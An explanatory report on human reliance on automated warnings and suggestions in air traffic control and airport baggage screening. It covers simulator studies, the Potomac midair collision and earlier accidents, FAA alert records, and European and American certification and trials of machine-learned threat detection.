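Warnings on the radar display may have drawn attention from routine work. Controllers must tell pilots to change to the next sector's radio frequency before the aircraft leaves the current sector. They did this correctly and on time for 79 percent of flights when warnings appeared on both the radar display and the assistant's display, and for 83 percent when warnings appeared only on the assistant's. The difference, across 2,272 flights, was statistically significant, but the test treated each flight as independent even though the same eight people handled all of them. With warnings on both displays, controllers also brought a smaller share of arriving aircraft to the required altitude in time (87.5 percent compared with 92.4 percent, across 268 flights), but that difference could be due to chance.

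A late change of frequency is less serious than a missed conflict, so the delay may be an acceptable trade-off. But observers also rated controllers as planning ahead slightly less and being slightly less aware of the traffic when they had the improved software and warnings on the radar display. Willems and colleagues call these effects small and interpret them as a tendency to wait for the software instead of searching for conflicts. The controllers' own workload ratings did not change reliably with the position of the warnings.

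Four days in a simulator also can't show whether controllers become worse at detecting conflicts after years of help. Instructors raised a related worry when the FAA introduced an earlier conflict probe on the assistant's display. Trainees had trouble showing that they could detect conflicts, because the software usually pointed them out well in advance. Their weaknesses often became clear only when they started training as radar controllers. Showing the same warnings on the radar display could delay that discovery further.

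All eight participants belonged to a national team that evaluates the en route system. They knew the software well and may have been quicker than most controllers to notice its faults. During the runs, some observers also pointed out situations that needed the participants' attention, although the researchers think this was too rare to affect the comparisons.

### Solutions in the controller's own style

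*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the tools in use identified possible conflicts and predicted flight paths but did not suggest what to do. The evidence on suggested solutions therefore comes mainly from simulations. In one FAA simulation, controllers solved potential conflicts quickly when they had an aid that suggested solutions, and most of their ratings favoured it. But speed and favourable ratings alone are weak evidence of safety, because controllers can also accept a bad suggestion quickly.

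Most research on suggested solutions is about what makes controllers accept them. A controller can usually keep two aircraft on crossing paths apart in several ways: turn either aircraft, pass it in front of or behind the other, change a speed, or divide the delay between both. Controllers have their own preferences among these solutions, and may resist software that suggests a different one.

*Strategic conformance* is the degree to which the software's solutions, and the reasoning behind them, match those of the individual controller. Researchers developed the idea partly in MUFASA, a European project, and it is the subject of Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017). The MUFASA team recorded how controllers solved conflicts by hand and later gave them suggestions that supposedly came from software. Some were the controller's own earlier solutions, and others differed from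 them.

Controllers accepted more suggestions, agreed with them more and responded faster when the suggestions matched their own style. But they also turned down 24 percent of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project.

Prejudice against machines is only one possible explanation for this result. Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way each time. They may also reject a solution because they can't tell from the display what it would achieve. Rejecting their own earlier solution isn't necessarily a mistake. If another solution is just as safe, they lose only the time spent considering the suggestion.

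#### The follow-up

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with 14 Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Five had an average of 8.7 years' experience. The other nine had finished a year of basic training and were just starting on-the-job training.

The simulated aircraft all flew at 27,000 feet, and the controllers could change their directions and speeds but not their altitudes. One conflict involved two aircraft crossing at a right angle. Each controller solved it four times, with other scenarios in between to make the repetition harder to notice. Two weeks later, the controllers met the same conflict with a suggested solution that they could accept or reject. Half of the suggestions followed the controller's own usual solution, and half followed a colleague's different but workable one.

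| Participants | Whose style the suggestion followed | Suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experienced controllers | Own or a colleague's | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| 9 trainees | Own | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| 9 trainees | A colleague's | 18 | 12 (67%) |

The trainees accepted suggestions in their own style more often, but the difference was only two suggestions and could easily be due to chance. Westin and colleagues describe this as a replication of the MUFASA result, which seems too strong for a difference that is, at most, in the same direction.

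The experienced controllers appear to have accepted almost every suggestion. Some said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, and one saw no reason to distrust the advice. The researchers had told participants that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, so accepting a workable solution and turning to other traffic was a sensible choice rather than over-reliance. Controllers might behave quite differently if they knew that some suggestions would fail.

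#### Do controllers agree with themselves?

Whether a controller was consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. Only three of the 14 turned the same aircraft to the right every time. But seven always made the first aircraft they turned pass behind the other, and four always made it pass in front. The remaining three did each twice. Every controller was consistent in at least three of the four attempts under at least one of four such ways of describing a solution. Having four to choose from makes some apparent consistency likely, so these results don't prove that each controller has a fixed style.

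Controllers' stated preferences also differed from what they did. Seven participants always solved the conflict so that aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards, nobody said they preferred that solution, and four said they would rather take B behind A. An aid that learned from these controllers' actions would therefore suggest a different solution from one that learned from their answers.

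Inconsistency could explain a large part of the MUFASA result, but something else also seems to have been involved. If controllers use their usual solution three times in four and reject any suggestion that differs from what they have in mind, they will reject their usual solution 25 percent of the time, very close to the 24 percent that MUFASA found. However, the trainees in the follow-up accepted two thirds of the suggestions based on a colleague's style. If controllers accepted differing suggestions at that rate, inconsistency alone would lead them to reject only about 8 percent of their own solutions. This estimate is rough because it combines different people and a small sample.

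The researchers may also have matched the wrong feature. For example, they might replay a right turn because a controller always turned aircraft right, when the controller's aim was to pass behind the other aircraft. In slightly different traffic, the same turn might not achieve that. Westin and colleagues mention this problem for both experiments. In the follow-up, the suggestions also followed an average of the controller's earlier solutions instead of repeating one exactly, so some controllers may not have recognised their own style.

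#### The same solution from a person or a machine

To test for bias, the team told the five experienced controllers that the suggestions came from a controller in some runs and from software in others. The controllers rejected only one suggestion in total, so their choices can't show whether the stated source mattered.

The controllers rated solutions presented as human about 7 percent safer and 19 percent more like their own than the same solutions presented as the software's. They also rated working with the software about 11 percent riskier. These figures come from only a few people, and the other questionnaire showed no such difference. They are compatible with a mild preference for human advice, but they are not good evidence that prejudice caused a quarter of the replays in MUFASA to fail.

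### Whether explanations help

The nine trainees compared two displays of the same traffic. One showed which directions were blocked at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed this for every possible speed, producing triangles that made it easier to see which aircraft was in the way.

The trainees thought the triangles made the reason for a suggestion much easier to understand and gave a better overview of the possible solutions, but also found them more cluttered. They accepted suggestions equally often with both displays, and the match between the suggestion and their own style made no reliable difference with either. There were weak signs that the triangles led them to use speed changes more and inspect the diagram less often, but three trainees accounted for most of the speed changes.

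This is only a limited test of explanations, because both displays already showed a good deal of information and neither stated why the software suggested one workable solution over another. For example, a trainee could see that a right turn was possible, but not why it was better than a left turn.

MAHALO, a later European project, used machine-learned software and a clearer contrast between explanations. Controllers in its simulations saw a suggestion as a simple arrow, with a diagram, or with a diagram and text. The project also varied whether the suggestion matched the individual controller, a group average, or a solution the software had optimised. One reason was that people may need less explanation when software proposes what they would have done anyway. Varying the match and the explanation separately lets researchers tell whether controllers accept a suggestion because it is familiar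 or because the explanation is convincing.

Suggestions personalized for a controller may also need to match how much space the controller likes to leave between aircraft. Two suggestions may turn the same aircraft in the same direction but leave gaps of 5.5 and 8 miles. The FAA's eight controllers disagreed about whether a 5.5-mile gap deserved a warning, so some of them would probably have disliked a suggestion that left it. Explaining why the turn is efficient wouldn't help a controller who wants more room. Widening the gap might, but it would also send the aircraft further off its route.

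For safety, it is more important that an explanation helps controllers reject bad suggestions than that it increases acceptance. Westin and colleagues cite earlier research in which good explanations encouraged trust but could also hide the software's errors. Controllers can check an explanation that gives the expected gap and names the aircraft to be avoided, but not one that only calls a manoeuvre "optimal".

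### Accepting advice and accepting good advice

An acceptance rate counts sound and unsound suggestions together. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are sound and 50 would bring two aircraft too close to each other. The table compares three imaginary controllers.

| Controller's behaviour | Sound suggestions accepted | Unsound suggestions accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
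| Accepts everything | 950 | 50 | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of suggestions without telling them apart | 855 | 45 | 90% |
| Accepts 90% of sound and 20% of unsound suggestions | 855 | 10 | 86.5% |

If controllers are scored only on how often they accept suggestions, the most careful controller scores worst. The controllers in the last two rows have similar scores, although one accepts more than four times as many dangerous suggestions. Guo and colleagues drew this distinction between following advice too often and following it in the wrong cases.

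The MUFASA follow-up could not reveal the difference, because every suggestion solved the conflict. The researchers had also placed the surrounding aircraft where they wouldn't restrict the possible solutions. Failing to check the effect on a third aircraft is one of the main risks with resolution advisories, but in this experiment it would have had no consequences. The results are therefore informative about controllers' preferences but provide almost no evidence about whether they notice bad advice.

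The evidence on errors comes mainly from detection aids. Neither Metzger and Parasuraman nor Willems and colleagues tested whether a controller would follow a suggested turn that created a new conflict. This error may be harder to notice than a missing warning because the suggestion is a ready solution to a real problem.

Westin and colleagues mention an experiment with students who used a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20 percent of the time. One group agreed with it on most trials even when it was wrong. The experimenter suggested that these students were trying to measure the aid's reliability without mixing in their own mistakes. This may be reasonable in a laboratory, but a controller can't safely learn about resolution advisories by following them all.

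Matching the controller's style might even make wrong advice harder to catch. A second opinion is useful partly because its errors differ from one's own. If the software always suggested what the controller would have done, it could save time but never correct a mistake. A controller who had doubts about a plan might also drop them when the software proposed the same one. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conformance is unrelated to the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors.

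The researchers see it mainly as a way to introduce new software, since controllers may not use an aid they don't yet trust, and may need to use it before they trust it. They therefore propose that software start with familiar solutions and gradually suggest better ones as trust grows. But the controller would learn very little from months of agreement about how good the software's solutions are when they differ from the controller's own. Trust gained from familiar solutions might then carry over to unfamiliar ones that the controller ought to examine closely.

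Personalised suggestions may also suit the individual controller better than the job, because controllers hand aircraft to each other and need to understand what a colleague is doing with them. Westin and colleagues point out that this need favours common procedures over software that adapts to each person. A solution based on the group's average might be slightly less attractive to everyone but easier for the next controller to recognise.

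A better test would include some unsound suggestions and report separately how often controllers accepted the sound and unsound ones. It would also compare the results with those of controllers working alone, since someone who rejects a bad suggestion may still choose a bad manoeuvre. But such an experiment would need many participants. If twelve controllers each received 40 suggestions and 5 percent were unsound, there would be only 24 unsound suggestions to analyse. If controllers accepted six of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 47 percent, even if all 24 decisions were independent. Making more of the suggestions unsound would give a more precise estimate, but it would also give controllers more reason to be suspicious than a reliable tool at work would.

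## Accident investigations and alert records in air traffic control

Simulator experiments rarely include more than a dozen controllers, who know that nobody can be hurt. Accident investigations and records of everyday alerts come from real traffic. Investigators can combine radar data, radio and cockpit recordings, and interviews to reconstruct the chain of events, including when a warning sounded and what the controller did about it. But they can't tell how often the same behaviour does no harm, because nobody investigates when aircraft pass safely. Alert records cover hundreds of ordinary events, but reveal little about what the controllers were thinking.

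All the warning systems described here are rule-based.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

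One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so airplane pilots and helicopter pilots could hear the controller but not each other. The airliner, a regional jet, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. The controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead, to leave more space between arrivals for waiting aircraft to take off. The approach to runway 33 crossed the helicopter's route along the river.

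The controller relied on visual separation to keep the two aircraft apart. In this procedure, one pilot sees the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away and circling to runway 33. Radio interference removes the word "circling". The instructor pilot replies that he has the traffic in sight, and the controller approves visual separation. |
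| 90 | Twelve aircraft are on the controller's frequencies. |
| 26 | The conflict alert sounds in the tower and flashes on the radar display. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind it. A brief transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the instruction. |
| 15 | The instructor pilot says again that he has the aircraft in sight, and the controller approves visual separation again. |
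| 7 | The conflict alert stops. |
| 5 | Another airliner calls the controller, who is dealing with it when the collision occurs. |
| 0 | The alert restarts as the aircraft collide. |

#### A quick response that was too weak

The controller called the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, and part of that delay came from finishing an exchange with another helicopter. This was fast compared with a study cited by the NTSB, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. The alert may not have prompted the call, because the controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan.

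The controller asked whether the crew could see the jet but did not tell them where to look. FAA rules called for a safety alert giving each crew the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre such as a turn or a climb. The NTSB concludes that after such an alert either crew could have acted to avoid the collision. It attributes the controller's choice to his workload, since asking a question takes less thought than working out a direction, a distance and a safe manoeuvre, and he had spent 72 of the last 120 seconds speaking or listening on the radio.

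This alert began 26 seconds before the collision, which would have left little time to spare even with a perfect response. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds, and probably longer, for a controller to recognise an alert, decide what to do and radio the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond.

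The helicopter pilot's answers also gave the controller a reason to discount the alert. The NTSB thinks the instructor pilot never identified the jet. At the first call, it was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark, all visible only as points of light, and he probably picked out the wrong one. He seems to have kept expecting the traffic on his right, on the usual approach to runway 1, when the jet was coming from his left. But the controller had often seen visual separation work, and the pilot had twice confirmed that it was working this time. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) points out that controllers may overestimate how much a helicopter crew knows about nearby traffic. The controller's mistake resembles relying on a machine that wrongly indicates there is no danger, except that here the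 wrong information came from a person.

#### How common the alerts were

Tower staff told investigators that they heard conflict alerts "often". In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions. Some alerts lasted through several transmissions. Radar replays of the final 18 minutes show five separate activations. Controllers said that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the problem.

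There is little evidence that the controller had stopped taking alerts seriously, since he called the helicopter within six seconds. Wilson does list desensitisation as a concern, and the NTSB says that frequent nuisance alerts may lead to poor responses to critical ones. If false alarms did worsen his response, they may have done so by making a routine question seem sufficient, but no recording could prove this.

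A stronger criticism concerns how the alert looked and sounded. Three calculations can trigger it. Some predict where the aircraft are going and others consider only where they are now, but all of them produce the same sound and the same flashing letters. The controller must work out whether the aircraft are merely close or about to collide. The NTSB recommends that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and then train controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that improvements already available could vary the alert's colour or sound depending on which calculation triggered it.

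#### Warnings in the two cockpits

At about the time the controller called the helicopter, equipment on the jet announced "Traffic, traffic". The announcement did not give the helicopter's position, and the crew had learned not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. If the danger grows, the equipment normally issues an advisory to climb or descend. It suppresses these advisories below 900 feet during a descent, partly to prevent nuisance alerts near airports, and the jet was already below that height. In an NTSB simulation of the accident with newer equipment and a lower cut-off, the jet's crew received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 percent.

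The helicopter pilots had tablets with an application that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, the earliest warning available to anyone. The crew almost certainly did not see or hear it. Army pilots told investigators that they did not usually watch their tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound.

#### What made the warning necessary

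The first cause the NTSB lists is the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33. The accident helicopter was flying higher than that maximum, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. The tower also had enough staff on duty to give the helicopters their own controller. A better conflict alert might have prevented this collision, but the gap between the helicopter route and the runway approach would have stayed just as narrow.

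The NTSB also reports how often aircraft came close to each other near the airport, a figure that accident reports usually lack. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on the two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Controllers and pilots therefore had years of experience in which close encounters ended safely. The figures do not include how many of these encounters set off an alert, or how often a controller responded to an alert by asking whether the pilot had the traffic in sight. Without those numbers, nobody can tell how risky that response usually is.

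### Guam, Überlingen and Haneda

Three earlier accidents show other ways a warning can fail to help. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam hit a hill a few miles short of the runway, killing 228 people. The minimum-altitude warning should have alerted a controller to the low descent, but the FAA had inhibited it around the airport to reduce nuisance alerts. False alarms did harm here by leading the FAA to remove the warning, not by making controllers less responsive to it.

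In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided at cruising height over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions at night while maintenance had degraded the radar system, including the visual conflict alert. He noticed the conflict late and told the airliner to descend, but its crew also received a cockpit advisory to climb. They followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own cockpit advisory, which was to descend. Either source could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Pilots now learn to follow the cockpit advisory. According to the NTSB, the airline in the Washington accident trained its crews to do so even when it conflicted with a controller's instruction.

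In January 2024, a Japan Airlines jet landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport struck a coast guard aircraft that had entered the runway. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the airliner escaped. The tower's warning system was working, and a display marked the runway as occupied while the airliner was approaching, but the controller did not notice. The display changed colour without making a sound, so a controller looking out of the window, as the job also requires, would not see the warning.

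### What happens to ordinary alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues began their study because the FAA was worried about several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. They collected records from 5 en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic at and around airports. They also had radio recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum-altitude warnings. They counted a response if the controller said anything to a pilot or another controller that addressed the problem, whether before or after the alert.

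| | Alerts with recordings | No response | Estimated to have told controllers nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, en route | 231 | 62% | up to 87% |
| Conflict alerts, terminal | 376 | 44% | up to 81% |
| Altitude warnings, en route | 46 | 91% | up to 97% |
| Altitude warnings, terminal | 132 | 61% | up to 87% |

The estimates in the last column of the table combine alerts that received no response with alerts that began after the controller had already acted. Controllers had acted before the alert for 67 percent of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict. It would be misleading to call more than four in five conflict alerts "false", because the alerts that followed the controller's action could have been accurate warnings of real conflicts the controller had already noticed.

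A controller counted as giving "no response" may have looked at the display, seen that the aircraft would pass safely and sensibly said nothing, which would leave no trace on the recording. In conflict alerts, 52 percent of the aircraft en route and 43 percent in terminal airspace were on military, training or helicopter flights with arrangements that the controllers had agreed in advance. About a third of conflict alerts ended within 12 seconds en route or 15 seconds in terminal airspace, before any instruction given after the alert could have taken effect.

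Needless warnings can become routine. In one recorded conversation, a pilot asked why flying a published approach correctly set off low-altitude alerts. The controller replied that the safe heights in the software's grid were wrong, that he had to pass on the alerts anyway, and that he didn't know whether anyone would ever fix the grid.

#### What controllers do when they respond

Controllers usually responded to a conflict by giving information. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 91 percent received a traffic advisory or safety alert, and about a third received an instruction such as a turn or a change of altitude. Controllers followed up 37 percent of the advisories, for example by repeating the other aircraft's position or asking whether the pilot had it in sight. The question in the Washington tower was therefore a normal follow-up to an earlier advisory. It was wrong for that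 situation, but these records contain no evidence that controllers would have learned this from everyday experience.

When the first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for most control instructions. Allendoerfer and colleagues interpret this as controllers waiting to see how the situation develops. A delay that long would have been fatal in Washington, but the ordinary conflicts left enough time for it.

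None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample was followed by an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the rules that a controller should have prevented. This is reassuring about ordinary practice, but it doesn't rule out rare failures, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500 alerts at the 95 percent confidence level, even if every alert was independent. At the pace of the last 18 minutes in Washington, a tower would reach 500 alerts in about 30 hours. Measuring how often controllers mishandle an urgent alert would require a much larger sample.

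### Whether false alerts slow controllers down

Allendoerfer and colleagues inferred from research in other fields that nuisance alerts might make controllers less responsive, but they did not test this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect directly in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at American en route facilities. They judged 47 percent of the alerts false and counted a controller as having responded if an aircraft changed its path.

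Controllers at facilities with higher shares of false alerts were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered or respond to them late, and these facilities did not have more losses of separation. The team concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent and found that controllers often acted before the alert.

The 47 percent figure is consistent with the higher shares in the FAA study, which also counted accurate alerts that came after the controller had acted.

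The most plausible reason the effect is weaker here than in many laboratory studies is also that controllers act early. In those studies, a student busy steering a cursor may depend on an alarm to know when a gauge has failed. Controllers watch the traffic all the time, so for most conflicts the alert only confirms what they know. They can also check an alert more easily than a screener can check a frame on a bag. Even very frequent false alerts can do little harm if people rarely depend on the alerts.

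However, this makes the records a weak test of how controllers respond when they do depend on an alert. The important cases are urgent conflicts that the controller has missed. In the FAA study, 130 aircraft received their first response after the conflict alert began, but only three of those responses were instructions that the researchers could tie directly to the conflict. The median delay for those three was about four seconds, which is fast, but three aircraft are too few to show how reliably controllers respond to an alert they didn't expect.

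Comparing facilities also has limitations. If every facility has enough false alerts to make controllers somewhat sceptical, those with the most may look no worse than the others. Differences in staff, traffic and airspace could also hide an effect. The result is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect at en route centres, but weaker evidence about busy towers, where conflicts develop faster and controllers must divide their attention between the display and the window.

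Some systems give almost no true alerts. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* covers an air traffic system for upper airspace in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so the positive predictive value was below 1 percent. The system gave about one alert a day, far fewer than the Washington tower heard in the last half hour before the collision. The low frequency may make alerts less tiresome, but controllers would have almost never seen a correct one. They also had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including warnings when an aircraft departed from its route or its cleared height. The study suggests that controllers might come to disregard the alerts, especially if these sound like the system's other alarms. This worry is reasonable, but a count of false alerts can't show whether controllers disregard them.

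### Which failures better AI might address

The accidents and records involve several kinds of failure, and better software would help with some much more than others.

| What went wrong with the warning | Where it happened | What better AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | No clear case in these accidents; many ordinary alerts received no response, usually for good reason | Remove needless alerts, so that the rest deserve more attention |
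| Unseen | The runway display at Haneda; the helicopter's tablets in Washington | Very little, since a clear sound or a better position would help more |
| Switched off | The altitude warning at Guam; the jet's cockpit advisory below 900 feet | Reduce the nuisance alerts that led people to switch the warning off |
| Never given | The safety alert that the Washington controller should have given both crews | Suggest the wording and a manoeuvre, or send the warning straight to the pilots |
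| Contradicted | The controller's instruction at Überlingen; "in sight" in Washington | Help to detect the contradiction, although people still need a rule about what to follow |

AI can help most where nuisance alerts are the underlying problem. Many of these alerts occur because the software has no information about the controller's plan. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest research on making the alerts account for the controller's intent, which a learned system might infer from radio calls, past traffic and the instructions that controllers enter. Controllers and managers would then have less reason to suppress warnings. In 2000, the NTSB recommended reducing the areas in which the FAA suppressed altitude warnings, but seven years later Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended better suppression functions and more use of them, because they thought frequent nuisance alerts might be the greater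 risk. They proposed something like a snooze button, which would bring a suppressed alert back if the conflict lasted or became more urgent. This would make suppressing a warning less dangerous and would not require machine learning.

A learned filter could also suppress the wrong alert. If engineers trained it on how controllers had responded to alerts, it would learn that those between aircraft using visual separation seldom lead to a turn or a climb. In Washington, the pilot had reported the jet in sight and the controller had approved visual separation. A filter that gave alerts lower priority under those conditions might have suppressed this one, even though the conflict was real. Engineers would have few counterexamples to train on, since none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA sample led to an operational error. They could add simulated accidents, but would have to show that the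 simulations resemble the real conflicts that controllers miss.

Grading alerts by urgency seems a safer improvement, because it keeps the alert and changes only how noticeable it is. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended this in 2007. More than 17 years later, the Washington tower's alert still looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. A lack of AI did not cause this delay, though better prediction could make the grades more accurate.

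Earlier warnings may depend more on data than on learning. In another NTSB simulation, the jet received position reports broadcast by other aircraft. Its crew would have heard spoken warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, each giving the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. Those details would have indicated where to look, which the controller had not specified.

Software that suggested a manoeuvre might have helped an overloaded controller even more, but he would have had to trust it almost at once, with a dozen aircraft on his frequencies and less than half a minute left. Sending the instruction directly to the pilots would save time, but it would recreate the danger of Überlingen, where the crews had two sources of instructions and followed different ones. Even if the software were more accurate, the authorities would have to decide what a pilot should do when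 it and the controller disagree before anyone used it.

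## AI at the checkpoint: deployments, trials and covert tests

Machine-learned detection of prohibited items is now in everyday use at airports, so regulators have already had to decide what happens when the software and a person disagree about a bag. Outsiders know very little about how often the software errs at working checkpoints, whereas in the experiments with screeners, researchers chose the machine's errors and knew how many there were.

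### Frankfurt

Frankfurt Airport put the software into regular use in January 2026. The software runs on more than 50 CT scanners across all the terminals, according to *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, a statement from the airport's operator, Fraport. Passenger Terminal Today dates the statement to 22 January. Fraport calls the deployment a first in Europe. The software helps security staff evaluate the images, and the staff make the final decision.

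The manufacturer, Smiths Detection (2025), had announced the German certification the previous November. The Federal Police's technology centre issued it after tests against Standard 1, one of three EU standards for such software, and further German requirements. The certificate covers one scanner model in an approved configuration, so Smiths Detection has to coordinate software versions and updates with its customers.

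Fraport and the Federal Police also tested the software at the airport for several months, mainly to see whether it was suitable for use and fitted into the rest of the process. Fraport says the software makes checks more precise and more efficient, but gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or waiting time. The Federal Police say the trial results played an important role in the certification, so some figures must exist, but neither organisation appears to have published them.

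Staff make the final decision on every bag only if screeners still view every image. Fraport's description suggests that they do. In November, Smiths Detection described alarm-only viewing as an ambition.

### Who resolves which alarm

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* treats explosives alarms differently from alarms for other banned items. The table gives its cabin baggage rules, which applied from April 2023.

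| Equipment | Who examines each image | After an explosives alarm | After a prohibited-item alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine without automatic detection | A screener | – | – |
| Explosives detection system installed before July 2023, used alone | A screener | The screener decides, but an unclear object needs a second screening method | – |
| Newer explosives detection system, used alone | A screener | A second screening method | – |
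| Explosives detection system with prohibited-item detection | A screener or the prohibited-item software | A second screening method | The screener decides |

When an airport adds prohibited-item detection to an older scanner, its screeners therefore no longer decide what happens to bags flagged for explosives. Those bags get another check, such as a hand search or a trace test, whatever the screener thinks. The Swiss researchers recommended a similar automated decision after their screeners had dismissed many correct flags.

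The change makes it harder to compare an airport before and after it installs the software. The airport might find more explosives afterwards simply because screeners could no longer overrule the explosives detection system, even if the new software for guns and knives did not help.

The last row of the table also permits image on alarm only, since a person need not view an image that the prohibited-item software has analysed. Another part of the regulation requires screeners to reject or rescreen a bag if they cannot tell whether it contains anything prohibited, but no screener makes that judgement about a bag whose image is never viewed. The explosives detection system partly compensates, because it must also raise an alarm when something in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives.

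### What a pass in European testing covers

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states, coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that test centres in several countries use common methods to compare equipment with ECAC and EU standards. According to ECAC slides about the process, a manufacturer requests a test, a test centre carries it out, and a management group endorses the report before ECAC publishes a pass. National authorities receive performance information, while the public sees a list of products that met a standard.

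By 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed prohibited-item detection software from two developers, both at Standard 1. SeeTrue, which writes software for other firms' scanners, passed in January with two scanner models. Smiths Detection passed in April with its own scanner. Frankfurt had therefore started using Smiths Detection's software about eleven weeks before ECAC listed it, relying on the German certification. According to Smiths Detection (2024), the Netherlands had approved the software in October 2024 after the Dutch research organisation TNO tested it.

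Each entry names the versions of the detection algorithm and the part numbers of the trays, and the result is valid only for that configuration. In May, the management group accepted a changed configuration from Smiths Detection after concluding that the change did not affect detection. Reviewing changes this way is a sensible safeguard against updates that make the software worse. But an update could leave the hit rate unchanged and still alter which harmless objects the software marks, and the experiments with students suggest that some false flags are much harder to dismiss than others.

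ECAC states that it does not approve or certify equipment. Each country's authority does that, although equipment that passes the tests is automatically eligible for EU approval. Smiths Detection (2026) nevertheless announced an "ECAC certification" that clears the way for alarm-only screening, and SeeTrue calls its software "ECAC-approved".

The request form from ECAC (2023) defines a full test as a test of a fully functional equipment configuration. A pass is therefore evidence about the algorithm inside a particular scanner, but not about whether screeners believe correct flags or search less carefully when nothing is marked. The National Research Council made the same objection in 1999 to the FAA's certification of explosives detection equipment without its operators.

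Testing the algorithm alone is more informative about image on alarm only, where the whole system's hit rate can't exceed the algorithm's for the items it covers. But ECAC's list gives no hit rates or false alarm rates, so an outsider can't tell whether a product barely met the standard or comfortably exceeded it.

Performance may also change after an airport installs the equipment. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019), a report by the American government's auditors, raised this problem with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs screening at American airports. The TSA moved closer to the European system in June 2025, when it joined ECAC's evaluation process as an associated authority.

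### Las Vegas and Nashville

American checkpoints have been slower to adopt prohibited-item detection. In April 2024, scanners drew a red box around suspected explosives but did not mark guns or knives, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). The head of the TSA told a congressional hearing that the agency planned to use AI to help officers find other prohibited items.

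The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, had already paid for one such algorithm. Airport Improvement's *S&T Funded Weapons-Detection Algorithm Studied at Las Vegas International Airport* (2022) describes a two-week TSA study of it at a real checkpoint. Officers still reviewed every image, and the algorithm provided a second check. The TSA wanted to gather officers' opinions and evaluate the proposed procedure. DHS mentioned "encouraging preliminary results" from an earlier review of the algorithm but gave no figures.

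SeeTrue (2024) announced in October 2024 that DHS and the TSA had later demonstrated its software at the same airport, Nashville, on passengers' belongings. It did not say that officers saw only flagged images. SeeTrue (2026) describes a further demonstration there in June 2026 and says explicitly that it was of image on alarm only. The evidence that the TSA has tried this workflow concerns Nashville and comes from the company selling the software.

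SeeTrue calls the Nashville trial a "field operational assessment" and says the aim is to improve efficiency, security and passenger experience. It gives no measures or results for any of these, and doesn't say how many bags were screened, how long the trial lasted, or whether anyone checked the unflagged images as a precaution. Neither the TSA nor DHS appears to have published its own account.

"Image on alarm only" screening depends on two kinds of software. In a company statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, SeeTrue says its prohibited-item detection works alongside the scanner's explosives detection system. An officer sees a bag's image only if at least one of them raises an alarm. The officer therefore doesn't see any threat that both miss, and no longer sees the thousands of ordinary bags that normally teach people what harmless luggage looks like.

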